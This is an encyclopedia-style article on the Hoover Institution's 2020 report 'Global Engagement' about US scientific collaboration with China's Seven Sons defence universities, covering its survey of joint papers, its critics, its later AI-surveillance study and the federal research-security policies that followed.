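# The Hoover Institution report "Global Engagement: Rethinking Risk in the Research Enterprise" (2020)

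## Who wrote the report and what problem it addressed

*Global Engagement: Rethinking Risk in the Research Enterprise* is a study of scientific collaboration between the United States and the People's Republic of China. The Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University, released it on 30 July 2020. The first of its two chapters covers research that US scientists carried out with seven Chinese universities close to China's defence industry. Its authors argue that such work harms US interests even when it is unclassified and openly published. The second chapter proposes how universities should manage the risks of working with foreign partners.

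The study came out of Hoover's project on China's Global Sharp Power, chaired by senior fellow Larry Diamond. "Sharp power" means influence that a state exerts by covert or subversive means, as opposed to the open persuasion of "soft power". Hoover's announcement described the project's purpose as tracking Chinese efforts to subvert free societies and control global narratives. The study applied this concern to engineering papers, since its authors saw open research as another kind of access that Beijing could exploit. Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, gave the opening remarks at the launch, according to the Hoover Institution's event page, *Global Engagement* (2020). Diamond moderated a discussion among the three authors.

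Glenn Tiffert, a historian of modern China who was then a visiting fellow at Hoover, edited the report and co-wrote both chapters. He came to the subject through his research on how the Chinese government censors the historical record. When he talked about this research to academic institutions, an acquaintance told him to meet Jeffrey Stoff, a Chinese-language linguist and analyst in the US Department of Defense. Stoff became his co-author on the first chapter. Kevin Gamache, who co-wrote the second, was the chief research security officer of the Texas A&M University System. Research security means protecting research from theft, diversion and improper foreign influence.

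In a 2022 interview with David Barboza, *Jeff Stoff & Glenn Tiffert on Why the U.S. Needs to Do Its Homework*, Stoff explained how the first chapter began. While still in government, he had been examining informal, unclassified collaboration between US and Chinese institutions. He found that recipients of Defense Department funding for unclassified research in the United States were working with institutions in China's military-industrial base. He found more as he kept looking, and this work led to the chapter's survey of more than 250 joint projects.

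This is Stoff's own recollection, and he did not say how many grants or how much money was involved. At least one earlier case was public, though. Joske (2018) described it in *Picking flowers, making honey*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. University of Manchester scientists had written a paper with a visiting student from China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The paper credited grants from the US Air Force and Navy.

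### Why existing controls did not reach this work

Collaboration of this kind was mostly legal, mainly because of *National Security Decision Directive 189* (NSDD-189). The Reagan administration issued the directive in 1985, when the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excluded proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

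Under the directive, the products of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". When national security requires control, agencies impose it by classifying the research. A federal agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically after that. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it unless a statute allows it to. The policy therefore has no middle category for research that is open to most of the world but closed to some partners.

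The administration had evidence for this choice. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, had studied the leakage of US technology to the Soviet Union. It found significant leakage, but only a minor part came from universities and open scientific communication. The directive also contains the reservation that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. Tiffert and Stoff were in effect arguing that this problem had developed, with China in the Soviet Union's place.

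Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, a paper for Harvard's Ash Center, writes that senior officials reaffirmed the policy in 2001 and 2010, and credits it with helping to put American science at the forefront globally. *Fundamental Research* (2021), Stanford University's guidance for its researchers, was still based on the directive after an update in May 2025. Stanford is Hoover's parent university.

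Export controls are the other obvious instrument. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates exports of commercial and dual-use goods and technology. "Dual-use" means having both civilian and military (or policing) applications, and it applies to research as well as equipment. The bureau also maintains the Entity List of foreign bodies to which specified exports need a licence. To list a body, officials must have "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides on additions by majority vote.

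In most cases, an American professor can do research with a university on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its guidance that information resulting from fundamental research is not subject to the export regulations, so a collaboration that stays within fundamental research cannot fall under the list's licensing requirements. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), research is fundamental only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons.

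If an American engineer and a colleague at a listed university devise and publish a method for steering drones in formation, they need no licence for the research as long as it meets that definition. If the American then ships the colleague a sensor to test the method, the shipment may well need one, because the list restricts exports of the sensor but not the sharing of the idea. Joske gives the National University of Defense Technology as an example of how little a listing could change. The US government listed it in 2015 because of its supercomputers' role in nuclear weapons testing, but in 2018 substantial numbers of its scientists were still training abroad, some of them in the United States.

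Tiffert told Barboza that universities "generally conduct no systematic examination" of whether a collaboration is compatible with the national interest or human rights. They leave that to individual researchers, who tend to ask only whether the partner has the right skills and perhaps some funding. Stoff said this was because institutions don't have to check partners unless export rules require it, and because proper checking is difficult. Both men were speaking in 2022 about their later study of a Chinese artificial intelligence institute, but Hoover had made much the same complaint about both the government and universities at the 2020 launch.

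Hoover's announcement lists six risks. Some involve conduct that already broke rules, such as hiding foreign posts and funding from a US grant agency, or commercialising federally funded work in China against the terms of the grant. Better enforcement would deal with those. The list also includes American research reaching Chinese weapons programmes and mass surveillance, which could happen without anyone in the United States breaking a rule. On this risk, the authors were asking for more than compliance with existing law.

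### Military-civil fusion and the Seven Sons

Tiffert and Stoff wanted universities to consider who their research partners are, as well as the type of research and whether it is classified, which are the criteria in NSDD-189. Tiffert gave Barboza the example of facial recognition, which people use to unlock their phones and the Chinese state uses to watch its population. He saw the problem as less the technology than the partner and what the partner would do with it.

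Their reason was military-civil fusion, the Chinese state strategy of joining civilian and military science and industry. Joske describes it as an effort to let the military draw on the creativity of the civilian sector while China builds up its own arms industry, and reports that Xi Jinping called it a prerequisite for a strong military. Murphy similarly describes it as strengthening connections between the two sectors. The US government defined it more harshly in *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), as Chinese action "to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. The choice of definition matters for the argument because diverting foreign research is a more serious charge than linking universities with the military, and it needs evidence about particular projects. Such links exist in many countries, including the United States, and Murphy suggests that future work include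 a comparison with American universities that take defence funding.

The links are easiest to see at the seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defense: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. They report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecommunications, software and electronics and oversees the defence industry, while most Chinese universities report to the Ministry of Education or a provincial government.

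Murphy traces the arrangement to the 1950s, when China copied the Soviet practice of giving each ministry its own specialised universities. A defence science commission took charge of the original seven in 1961. Two of those, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, later left the group, and two others joined. In 1999 the government moved most universities away from the specialised ministries. The Seven Sons were among the exceptions, and in 2008 they came under the newly created industry ministry.

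By Murphy's account, the ministry controls the universities in three main ways. First, it funds them, and they appear among 70 bodies on its budget. Second, it has a role in choosing their party secretaries, presidents and vice-presidents, either making the appointment or attending the meeting that announces it. In May 2018, for instance, the ministry's party committee confirmed two vice-presidents of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics after their probation. Third, it gives the universities guidance. Their yearbooks record visits such as one in January 2018, when a ministry personnel official sat in on the annual work report of Harbin Engineering University's leadership.

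The Seven Sons, however, are not military academies. They report to a ministry with a large civilian remit, whereas the National University of Defense Technology reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Yet a disproportionate share of their graduates join defence contractors, and Murphy cites Chinese research showing a steady rise in their joint patents with the defence industry, especially since 2010. A defence agency under the same ministry said in 2016 that it concentrates its support for higher education on the seven, and called them "military engineering universities". Murphy could not establish what this support consists of. He concludes that collaboration with them carries a heightened risk, but that American universities should still judge each case by the project, the people and the field.

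The US government had reached its own view of the seven, though slowly:

| University | On the Entity List since |
|---|---|
| Beihang University | May 2001 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2016 or earlier |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | June 2020 |
| Harbin Engineering University | June 2020 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | December 2020 |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | December 2020 |
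| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | December 2020 |

The date for Beihang comes from Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern* (2022). The two Harbin universities joined the Entity List eight weeks before the Hoover launch. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave as its grounds that both had acquired, or tried to acquire, US goods for PLA programmes, and that Harbin Institute of Technology had sought US technology for missiles. The bureau gave the same grounds, except for the missiles, for the last three universities in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Entry* (2020). So four of the seven were on the list when the study appeared. No more than two were on it between January 2013 and March 2019, the period from which Tiffert and Stoff drew their papers,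 so an American scientist who consulted the list in those years would have found no warning about the other five.

### Earlier studies and the visa proclamation

Hoover presented the 2020 report as building on *China's Influence and American Interests*, a study by a working group under Diamond and Orville Schell of the Asia Society. The group first released that study in November 2018 and revised it as a book in 2019. *China's Influence and American Interests* examined Chinese influence on American politics, universities, media and business, with technology as one of several topics. The group concluded that China was exploiting the openness of the American economy as well as resorting to espionage and theft.

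Diamond and Schell wrote in *China's Influence and American Interests* that they did not want fewer Chinese graduate students, even in "sensitive" scientific fields. They preferred to vet applicants for undisclosed ties to Chinese intelligence and security agencies, and then welcome the great majority. Susan Shirk, a member of their working group, still thought the study overstated the threat. In a dissent quoted in The China Project's *Chinese Communist Party influence ops*, she objected that it mixed legitimate activities with illegitimate ones. The 2020 study is open to a similar objection, since its list of risks runs from breaches of grant rules to lawful joint research. Its authors could reply that they specifically wanted universities to look at lawful research.

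Joske's report for ASPI, published a month before the 2018 Hoover study, is closer in subject to "Global Engagement." He estimated that the PLA had sponsored more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, about 500 of them in the United States. Dozens had hidden their military affiliation, some by claiming to come from institutes that did not exist. Joske counted people who worked for the armed forces, while Tiffert and Stoff studied universities outside the military, where a foreign partner would have had less reason to be suspicious and the connection to weapons is harder to prove.

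By 2020 the Trump administration was acting on similar concerns, first through the Justice Department's China Initiative and then through visa restrictions. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020, suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to any body that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. It exempted undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of US citizens and people in fields that would not contribute to the strategy. The proclamation named no universities and left the State Department to decide whom it covered. Murphy cites a Georgetown University study that found the Seven Sons were probably among the universities affected.

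This was blunter than what Diamond and Schell had recommended, because a past degree from certain universities could be enough to keep someone out. The proclamation also told the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of Chinese students and researchers already in the United States who met the same criteria. It restricted visas but not joint research, so a researcher in Harbin or Xi'an could keep writing papers with American colleagues.

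## What the survey of joint papers found and what it can show

Tiffert and Stoff surveyed joint papers of this kind for their first chapter. This account of the survey is based on the Hoover Institution's announcement and press reports, mainly NTD's *Report Finds 250 US Collaborations with Chinese Military-Tied Researchers* (2020). NTD is hostile to the Chinese government, but it quotes the study directly and its basic figures agree with Hoover's.

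### The 254 papers

Tiffert and Stoff examined 254 scientific and engineering papers that researchers at 115 American universities and government-backed laboratories had written with colleagues at the Seven Sons. The papers, some in English and some in Chinese, came from a Chinese state-backed database and appeared between 1 January 2013 and 31 March 2019. Their subjects ranged from new energy technologies to aeronautical engineering.

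The survey had the advantage of including Chinese-language papers. Murphy took his figures for the Seven Sons from the Web of Science, a citation database, and points out that his English-only data miss the networks behind Chinese-language publications.

The survey found 254 papers over six and a quarter years, or about 41 a year across all seven Chinese universities. If each paper counts once, the average for the whole period is 2.2 papers for each of the 115 American institutions. Many of those institutions must have had only one or two.

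These figures are far too low to be a full count. Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, report that American institutions wrote about 27,000 papers with Chinese military or defence-supporting institutions between January 2019 and January 2025. Their count includes many more Chinese institutions than the seven, but it is over a hundred times as large as the Hoover report's and covers a slightly shorter period. Harvard researchers alone wrote more than 140 papers with the Seven Sons, according to a congressional count that Salinas reported in *Ivy League Elite Quietly Collaborated With China's Top Defense Universities*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire.

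Neither Hoover's announcement nor the press reports explain how Tiffert and Stoff selected the 254 papers. If they picked papers that looked troubling, their findings describe bad cases. If they took everything a search returned, the findings depend on what the database held. Either way, the number does not measure how much joint research was going on.

### What the Chinese coauthors had left out

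Tiffert and Stoff found that some of the Chinese coauthors had worked on classified PLA projects, apparently including weapons programmes, and that some had worked for large state-run defence companies. Others had connections with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Some had obscured their defence work in their CVs or left it out, and some posted no CV on their faculty pages.

Neither Hoover nor NTD gives a number for any of these groups, so the coauthors with classified work could be a handful or a majority. Work on a classified weapons project gives an American partner good reason to stop and ask questions, but a missing CV does not, since plenty of academics neglect their web pages.

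Tiffert and Stoff also found that some Chinese researchers gave their affiliation in English as a "state key laboratory" when the Chinese name was "national defense key laboratory". Later evidence supports this finding. When Stoff and colleagues looked at 45 Chinese defence laboratories in 2026, only two had any English name containing the word "defense". One of the others, at Harbin Institute of Technology, is the State Key Laboratory of Advanced Welding and Joining. Stoff and colleagues say that China's main missile design and production facility helps to run it, but an American engineer who read only the English name would think it was a welding laboratory. Many civilian laboratories in China are also state key laboratories, so the title does not identify a defence laboratory, and somebody has to check the Chinese name.

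Researchers from several of the US Energy Department's national laboratories had published with researchers at six of the seven universities. Some Chinese students from the seven also wrote in their dissertations that they had received support from the US National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health. If those statements were accurate, American taxpayers had helped pay for research training at universities with close ties to the PLA.

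### From shared authorship to military harm

Tiffert and Stoff argued from these findings that the Chinese partner serves the military and that working together gives it American know-how, which it can divert to weapons. They concluded that the collaboration harms the United States "even if the relevant research is unclassified, considered basic or fundamental" and ends up in an open journal. In a passage that Taiwan News quoted, they went further and wrote that American scholars "have been contributing directly to the PRC's military modernization".

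The military connection is the best supported of these claims, given the industry ministry's control of the seven universities and the survey's findings about individual coauthors. But these universities are very large. Murphy counts more than 35,000 papers over roughly a decade by authors affiliated only with Beihang. Electrical and electronic engineering and materials science are the leading fields at nearly all of the seven, and both are as useful for designing cars as for designing missiles. A coauthor's own work is therefore better evidence of a military connection than the name of the university.

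Universities other than the seven also have military ties. Murphy cites research showing that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for secret work connected with weapons production. Anyone who treats such ties as disqualifying would have to apply the argument to all of these universities or explain why not.

It is harder to tell from a list of authors whether know-how passed to the Chinese side. Murphy notes that publication data do not show which partner led the work. Colleagues in China told him that Chinese laboratories often supply labour and expensive equipment for projects that American scientists design and lead. This anecdotal evidence could support either side, because the Americans would be getting cheap help while the Chinese researchers would be learning from the scientists who designed the projects. Stoff and colleagues concede that publication data are "a crude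 measure" and show little about what the partners did together.

Investigators have alleged some serious transfers of research to China. The September 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse*, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a Duke University laboratory that used US Air Force money to build a prototype "invisibility cloak" in 2006, which deflected microwave beams around an object. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student on the project, encouraged a collaboration with a Chinese laboratory, and Duke's faculty approved it. By 2009 Liu had published more advanced cloaking work with that laboratory. The committee says that Liu allegedly passed proprietary research to China without Duke's knowledge, and that Duke lost patent and licensing opportunities as a result. The case supports the idea that joint work can create opportunities for improper transfers. It is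 much weaker evidence that lawful, published research is harmful in itself, because the alleged damage came from material that Liu had no right to share.

To show harm, Tiffert and Stoff would also have needed to know how the research was used. They selected papers by who had written them, regardless of whether the work helped the PLA, so the headline figure of 254 does not measure how often the research caused harm. Hoover and NTD mention no comparison with papers from Chinese universities that have weaker military ties, which might have shown whether the seven were unusual.

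*Fox in the Henhouse* contains one piece of direct evidence that joint research benefited China's military. The committee obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body, about a 12-year partnership between an American professor and a Chinese institution. The document credits the partnership with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies" for advanced weapons, including methods of additive manufacturing (3D printing). The professor had worked for more than a decade on research funded by the US Defense Department. An official tribute may exaggerate what a partnership achieved, but a few dozen such documents would make a far stronger case than several thousand more joint papers, because they would be Chinese accounts of a military benefit, which a count of papers cannot provide.

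### The open-science objection

Defenders of open research object that the results are public anyway. An engineer in Harbin can read a paper by two Americans as easily as one by an American and one of the engineer's own colleagues. On this view, the United States would lose a research partner by ending the collaboration, without keeping the results from China. NSDD-189, which leaves unclassified fundamental research open, is based on the same reasoning.

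The House Select Committee on China gives the fullest reply in an appendix to *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), its report on NASA. The committee argues that a paper leaves out the failed experiments, the adjustments that made the equipment work, and the reasons for choosing one method over another. A partner inside the project learns these things and sees results before publication. The committee also points out that some fundamental research later becomes the basis of classified programmes, and by then the partner already understands it. It adds that Chinese institutions would not pursue joint projects so eagerly if they could get everything from the journals.

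This is a good answer to the claim that collaboration gives away nothing beyond the paper, but how much it gives away depends on the project. Two groups that have run experiments together for ten years will have shared a great deal, while a coauthor who emailed one statistical analysis may have learned very little. The committee accepts that coauthorship covers a range of relationships, and it would leave out papers with dozens or hundreds of authors. Its point about eagerness applies in both directions, since American scientists also seek out these partnerships and presumably learn from them.

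The committee puts the burden of proving who gains more from collaboration on those who want to continue it. They would have to show that a Chinese defence-linked partner supplied something unique and significant that the United States could not have found at home or among its allies. Evidence would include a prototype or a new military capability. Very little fundamental research anywhere could pass that test. For evidence of harm, the committee points to prosecutions, settlements and other investigations, but it accepts a shared author list as evidence when it counts risky collaborations. A government can reasonably demand more caution from researchers whose work it funds, but that is a weaker reason to discourage joint papers it did not fund, which Tiffert and Stoff's argument also covered.

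In an October 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China answered further objections, including that stricter rules would damage academic freedom and burden universities. The committee announced the report in *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026).

### Larger counts after 2020

Murphy's figures for 2013 to 2022 put the 254 papers in context. The United States was the Seven Sons' leading foreign partner, ahead of Britain, Australia, Singapore and Canada in 2022. But the seven universities did most of their research without foreign partners. Purely Chinese work made up about 76 per cent of the English-language papers at Northwestern Polytechnical University and almost 90 per cent at Harbin Institute of Technology. American coauthors contributed to a minority of the output, though that minority may have been important.

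Joint papers with the United States rose steadily for six years and then began to fall in 2019. Murphy does not know why, and he did not check whether other Chinese universities saw the same decline. The Hoover study, the visa proclamation and the 2020 additions to the Entity List cannot have started the decline, because they all came later.

Murphy prefers to judge each case separately, and his data help to explain why. Harbin Engineering University is the only one of the seven with a large output in marine engineering and oceanography, and it has formal ties to the Chinese navy. An American oceanographer has more to worry about there than a computer scientist might at another of the seven. He argues that a blanket ban could cut American universities off from talent, from work unrelated to defence, and from work that helps them understand what China is doing.

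Other researchers have since counted joint papers on a much larger scale. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House committee found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that credited Defense Department funding and had a Chinese partner. In just over half, the partner belonged to China's defence research and industrial base. The House Select Committee on China's *Containment Breach* (2025) applied the same method to papers funded by the Energy Department. About half of the papers it found involved researchers with military affiliations, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says*.

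| Count | Joint papers included | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiffert and Stoff | With the Seven Sons | January 2013 to March 2019 | 254 |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Defense Department funding, any Chinese partner | June 2023 to June 2025 | about 1,400 |
| *Containment Breach* | Energy Department funding, any Chinese partner | June 2023 to June 2025 | about 4,350 |
| Stoff and colleagues | With 45 Chinese defence laboratories | January 2019 to July 2025 | 1,793 |
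| Stoff and colleagues | With any Chinese military or defence-supporting institution | January 2019 to January 2025 | about 27,000 |

The rows show that the collaborations Tiffert and Stoff worried about were common, and that many continued after 2020 with federal funding. Because the rows measure different things, they are not evidence of growth.

The count of 45 laboratories is the closest successor to the 2020 survey. Stoff and colleagues improved on the survey by asking whether the Chinese government had designated a particular laboratory for defence work, a narrower test than whether a whole university has military ties. They started with more than 200 candidates, searched the Dimensions publications database, and left out papers with more than 15 authors. After years of federal warnings and new security offices on campus, they had expected a clear drop in joint papers in 2024 and 2025,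 but found only a modest one. This need not contradict Murphy, whose data end in 2022 and cover a different set of institutions.

The numbers still need careful interpretation. The State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University has the most American coauthors and accounts for 285 of the 1,793 papers. Stoff and colleagues admit that no current authoritative source explicitly calls it a national defence laboratory, and they infer its status from its work for the PLA. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, leads the American list with 88 papers, but most of its joint work came from one senior professor and one group at Central South. Texas A&M University has 49, even though the chief research security officer of its university system co-wrote Hoover's second chapter.

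Stoff and colleagues also report that the papers credited at least $943.5 million in federal grants, almost 72 per cent of it from the National Science Foundation. The total leaves out contracts to run federal laboratories and ten grants for which they had no figures, but it counts every other grant in full. A single grant can support many papers, so the amount spent on work with the Chinese laboratories may have been much smaller.

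The government has begun to act on ties like these without settling what they prove. The Star's *Harvard, MIT among 30 US universities ordered to audit China research ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered the audits in August 2026, and that a higher education group complained the Pentagon had implied wrongdoing without presenting evidence. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that universities were cutting foreign ties by October to comply.

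### Artificial intelligence and "Eyes Wide Open"

Neither Hoover's announcement nor the press reports mention artificial intelligence (AI) among the findings of the 2020 survey. Tiffert and Stoff addressed AI in a second study, *Eyes Wide Open: Ethical Risks in Research Collaboration with China*, which they presented in December 2021. The study examines the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation, a leading centre for AI, brain science and biometrics (identifying people by their physical features). According to the Hoover Institution, the institute also works closely with China's public security authorities on mass surveillance.

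Tiffert told Barboza that 224 American research institutions appeared in the data. He and Stoff withheld the names because they thought the problem was systemic and did not want readers to focus on particular universities. The institute's international work included computer vision, which is software that interprets images. One line of research was automatic tracking of people and vehicles through crowds across large camera networks. Another was recognising people at a distance by their gait or irises, even at night or when masked.

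Here Tiffert and Stoff traced the technology further than they had in 2020. They found dozens of companies that grew out of the institute and studied five that served surveillance and defence clients. Stoff said that Tan Tieniu, one of the institute's founders, part-owned or helped lead at least four companies whose stated business was surveillance and whose products were used in Xinjiang. Institute researchers had also written papers with staff of the Ministry of Public Security and acknowledged funding from the ministry. This evidence connects the institute to the police as a customer, but it does not establish that an American coauthor's contribution went into any of the products.

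Medical research was harder to judge. Almost 40 per cent of the papers involved American collaboration in medicine and neuroscience funded by the National Institutes of Health. Stoff accepted that this research was probably sound and worth funding. He objected that more than 80 per cent of the papers crediting the agency had a connection to the institute's National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition, which works mainly on computer vision and surveillance. A scientist studying the brain could therefore be helping colleagues of people who develop surveillance software.

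In *Trading one authoritarian for another* (2022), an article for Stanford's student newspaper, Edward Mocarski attacked the study as a plan for "Thought Police". Mocarski, an emeritus professor of microbiology and immunology at the university, argued that examples from AI surveillance are weak evidence about ordinary scientific collaboration, most of which has no military use. He wrote that the federal government already scrutinizes weapons and intelligence research. He thought the United States should answer China's rise by matching its spending on science, and he feared that more innocent researchers would lose their careers.

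Mocarski was right that the proposals were broad. Tiffert and Stoff wanted federal agencies to refuse money for projects involving any entity in an authoritarian country that supports mass surveillance and human rights abuses. That rule would apply to the neuroscientist as well as the specialist in gait recognition. Mocarski's confidence in existing scrutiny is less convincing, because export rules largely exempt fundamental research. Peer review, which he also relied on, tests whether a result is sound but doesn't affect what a partner does with it.

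Tiffert told Barboza, "We're not calling for decoupling, by any means." He wanted universities to act like investors in emerging markets, who investigate the risks and then accept some and refuse others. But in the same interview, Stoff said there is "no safe zone in China" for critical technology, because the Communist Party can divert research from any institute, even one that has passed a thorough check. If Stoff is right, no investigation could establish that a joint project in AI was safe, and very few projects would count as low-risk under Tiffert's approach.

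Stoff has since asked governments to prohibit, by default, partnerships with the military, subsidiaries of state arms companies and bodies that China officially designates for defence work. This rule is clearer than the one in *Eyes Wide Open*, but it would apparently not cover most of the Institute of Automation, which belongs to a civilian academy.

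## What the report recommended and what was adopted

"Global Engagement" addressed most of its recommendations to universities and laboratories. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, it recommended that universities vet foreign partners and funders before a project starts, examine the terms they offer, and review the collaboration periodically afterwards. Specialists in the relevant country and scientific field should take part in these decisions. It also recommended that each institution set up a review office to hold staff to the new procedures. The procedures would apply to all foreign engagements, so they would also cover a chemist's work with a colleague in Denmark, though presumably with less scrutiny.

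"Global Engagement" also proposed common ethical standards that would bar partnerships from contributing to uses that violate democratic values or human rights. A university can refuse a partner on those grounds, but it can guarantee little about how results are used after publication, when anyone can use them. In practice, it has to apply the standards using what it can learn about the partner beforehand.

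A university has no intelligence service and cannot easily find out which Chinese laboratories work on missiles. *Global Engagement* therefore recommended that the US government sponsor a body in which several agencies would share information with universities and help them with compliance. It also called for more research into whether American taxpayers were funding technology for China's strategic benefit.

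### OPSEC and maturity models

The second chapter, by Tiffert and Gamache, proposed operational security (OPSEC) as the governing standard for assessing foreign partners. OPSEC is a method from military and intelligence work. President Reagan made it government policy in January 1988 with National Security Decision Directive 298, which required agencies with sensitive national security work to set up OPSEC programmes. The method deals largely with unclassified information, because an adversary can often work out a secret from travel bookings, job advertisements and other details that look harmless separately. The directive describes five steps:

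1. Identify the critical information, meaning the facts an adversary would need in order to do harm.
2. Analyse the threats: who wants this information, and what they are able to do to get it.
3. Analyse the vulnerabilities, which are the ways that ordinary activity could expose it.
4. Assess the risk, by weighing how likely exposure is and how much damage it would do.
5. Apply countermeasures where the risk justifies their cost.

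OPSEC probably appealed to Tiffert and Gamache because its analysts start with what an adversary wants, whereas officials applying NSDD-189 ask whether research is classified. In slides for the National Academies, *Understanding Research Security & Integrity Risks Concerning the PRC*, Tiffert and Diamond (2024) argued that older controls were failing because critical technologies increasingly begin in universities and companies and reach the military later. They added that physical controls achieve little when people collaborate remotely.

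Armed forces use operations security (OPSEC) to keep their plans secret, but universities exist largely to publish, so treating forthcoming papers as critical information would defeat much of their purpose. OPSEC makes more sense for protecting the know-how that a partner picks up outside the published paper.

Hoover's other technical proposal was maturity modelling, which grades how far an organisation has turned a practice into routine. The best-known scale, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute designed for judging software developers, has five levels. At a university on the lowest level, a professor with doubts about a partner would email whoever might know something. On the second level, some departments would have a repeatable check, and on the third the whole university would follow one written procedure. On the fourth, the university would also measure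 its results, for instance by counting the military ties it discovered only after approving a project. On the fifth, it would use those figures to improve the procedure.

Hoover did not specify the intended scale in its announcement. On any such scale, a university can earn a high grade for following its procedure consistently, even if the procedure gives poor answers.

### A hypothetical paper on underwater acoustics

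Suppose that a professor at Harbin Engineering University invites an American laboratory to write a paper on how sound travels in shallow water. The Americans would contribute a method for picking out faint signals from background noise. Both sides intend to publish their results in an open journal. (This example is hypothetical.)

An export-control officer would find the university on the Entity List and ask whether the laboratory planned to send it any equipment, software or controlled technology. If the project was fundamental research and the laboratory planned to send none of these, the officer would check nothing further.

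An OPSEC reviewer would then ask what the American group knows that the Harbin group would want. The critical information is less likely to be the finished method, which everybody will be able to read about, than the versions that failed, the tricks for tuning the method to real recordings, and anything the laboratory is doing for the US Navy. The reviewer would next assess the threat. Murphy found that Harbin Engineering University has formal ties to the Chinese navy, but the reviewer would also need to know what this professor works on and who pays for it.

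The next step is to identify the vulnerabilities, which here are weekly video calls, a shared folder of code, and perhaps a visiting student with a login to the laboratory's server. The risk depends heavily on the project. Tracking whales with public recordings is much less risky than finding quiet submarines, even if some of the mathematics is the same. Tiffert and Diamond give joint work on using artificial intelligence to detect submarines in the South China Sea as an example that goes too far. The laboratory might refuse the invitation, or it might accept but use only public recordings, keep its navy code on a separate server, and ask for a new review if the topic changes.

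Some countermeasures could make the export rules apply again. If the laboratory agreed with a sponsor to keep part of the method out of the paper for security reasons, that part might no longer count as fundamental research, and explaining it to researchers at Harbin could require a licence.

Checking even one paper this way takes a lot of work. It requires people who can read the professor's Chinese CV, patents and funding acknowledgements, and who know enough about sonar to interpret them. A large university system can hire such people, but a small college with one compliance officer probably cannot. A reviewer who doesn't read Chinese may also mistake a defence laboratory for a civilian one, because some have misleading English names, as the survey showed.

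A partner who hides a military affiliation is even harder to detect. Tiffert and Diamond reproduced a 2023 job advertisement from one of the Seven Sons that offered a research budget of $280,000 to $640,000 a year. It was posted in a private WeChat group for Chinese scholars and students in the United States, where university reviewers were unlikely to see it. According to the Hoover Institution, researchers found in a later report, which Tiffert co-edited, that more and more information about Chinese research was disappearing from public view. A search that turns up nothing is therefore weak evidence that a partner is safe.

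### NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act

Within six months of the Hoover launch, the federal government began to require more of universities, but it did not require them to vet research partners, which was central to Hoover's proposal. In January 2021, just before President Trump's first term ended, the White House released National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). According to EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026), the memorandum directed agencies to require a research security programme from any institution that receives at least $50 million a year in federal research funding. The programme must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, insider threats and, where appropriate, export-control training.

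NSPM-33 did more about disclosure. Six federal agencies had introduced common disclosure forms by February 2026, according to the Association of American Universities' summary *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). Agencies can use these forms to spot a hidden foreign post or grant, but the forms do little about lawful collaboration that a scientist reports honestly.

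The security programmes have taken a long time. The White House issued guidance in January 2022 and again in July 2024, yet on 25 November 2026 universities were still waiting for the final requirements. Cybersecurity is part of the difficulty. Officials told universities to have programmes "consistent with" a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but EDUCAUSE Review points out that the report contains no set of requirements to comply with. Two university groups spent nine months writing practices to fill the gap.

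Congress came closer to Hoover's recommendations in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Act established a permanent research security office at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and required researchers to certify that they had completed security training. Universities must also report to NSF each year any financial support of $50,000 or more from countries of concern. Section 10338 called for an organisation to share information on research security and help universities identify improper and illegal efforts to obtain their work. This organisation is much like the government-sponsored body that Hoover had proposed.

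### SECURE and the ARGUS tool

In July 2024, NSF responded to section 10338 by launching SECURE (Safeguarding the Entire Community of the U.S. Research Ecosystem), a five-year, $67 million programme. The University of Washington received $50 million to run the SECURE Center, which provides training and briefings. Texas A&M University received $17 million to run SECURE Analytics, which builds data sets and tools. Two of the 2020 report's three authors have leading roles in the analytical work. Gamache directs SECURE Analytics, and Tiffert leads Hoover's part in the programme.

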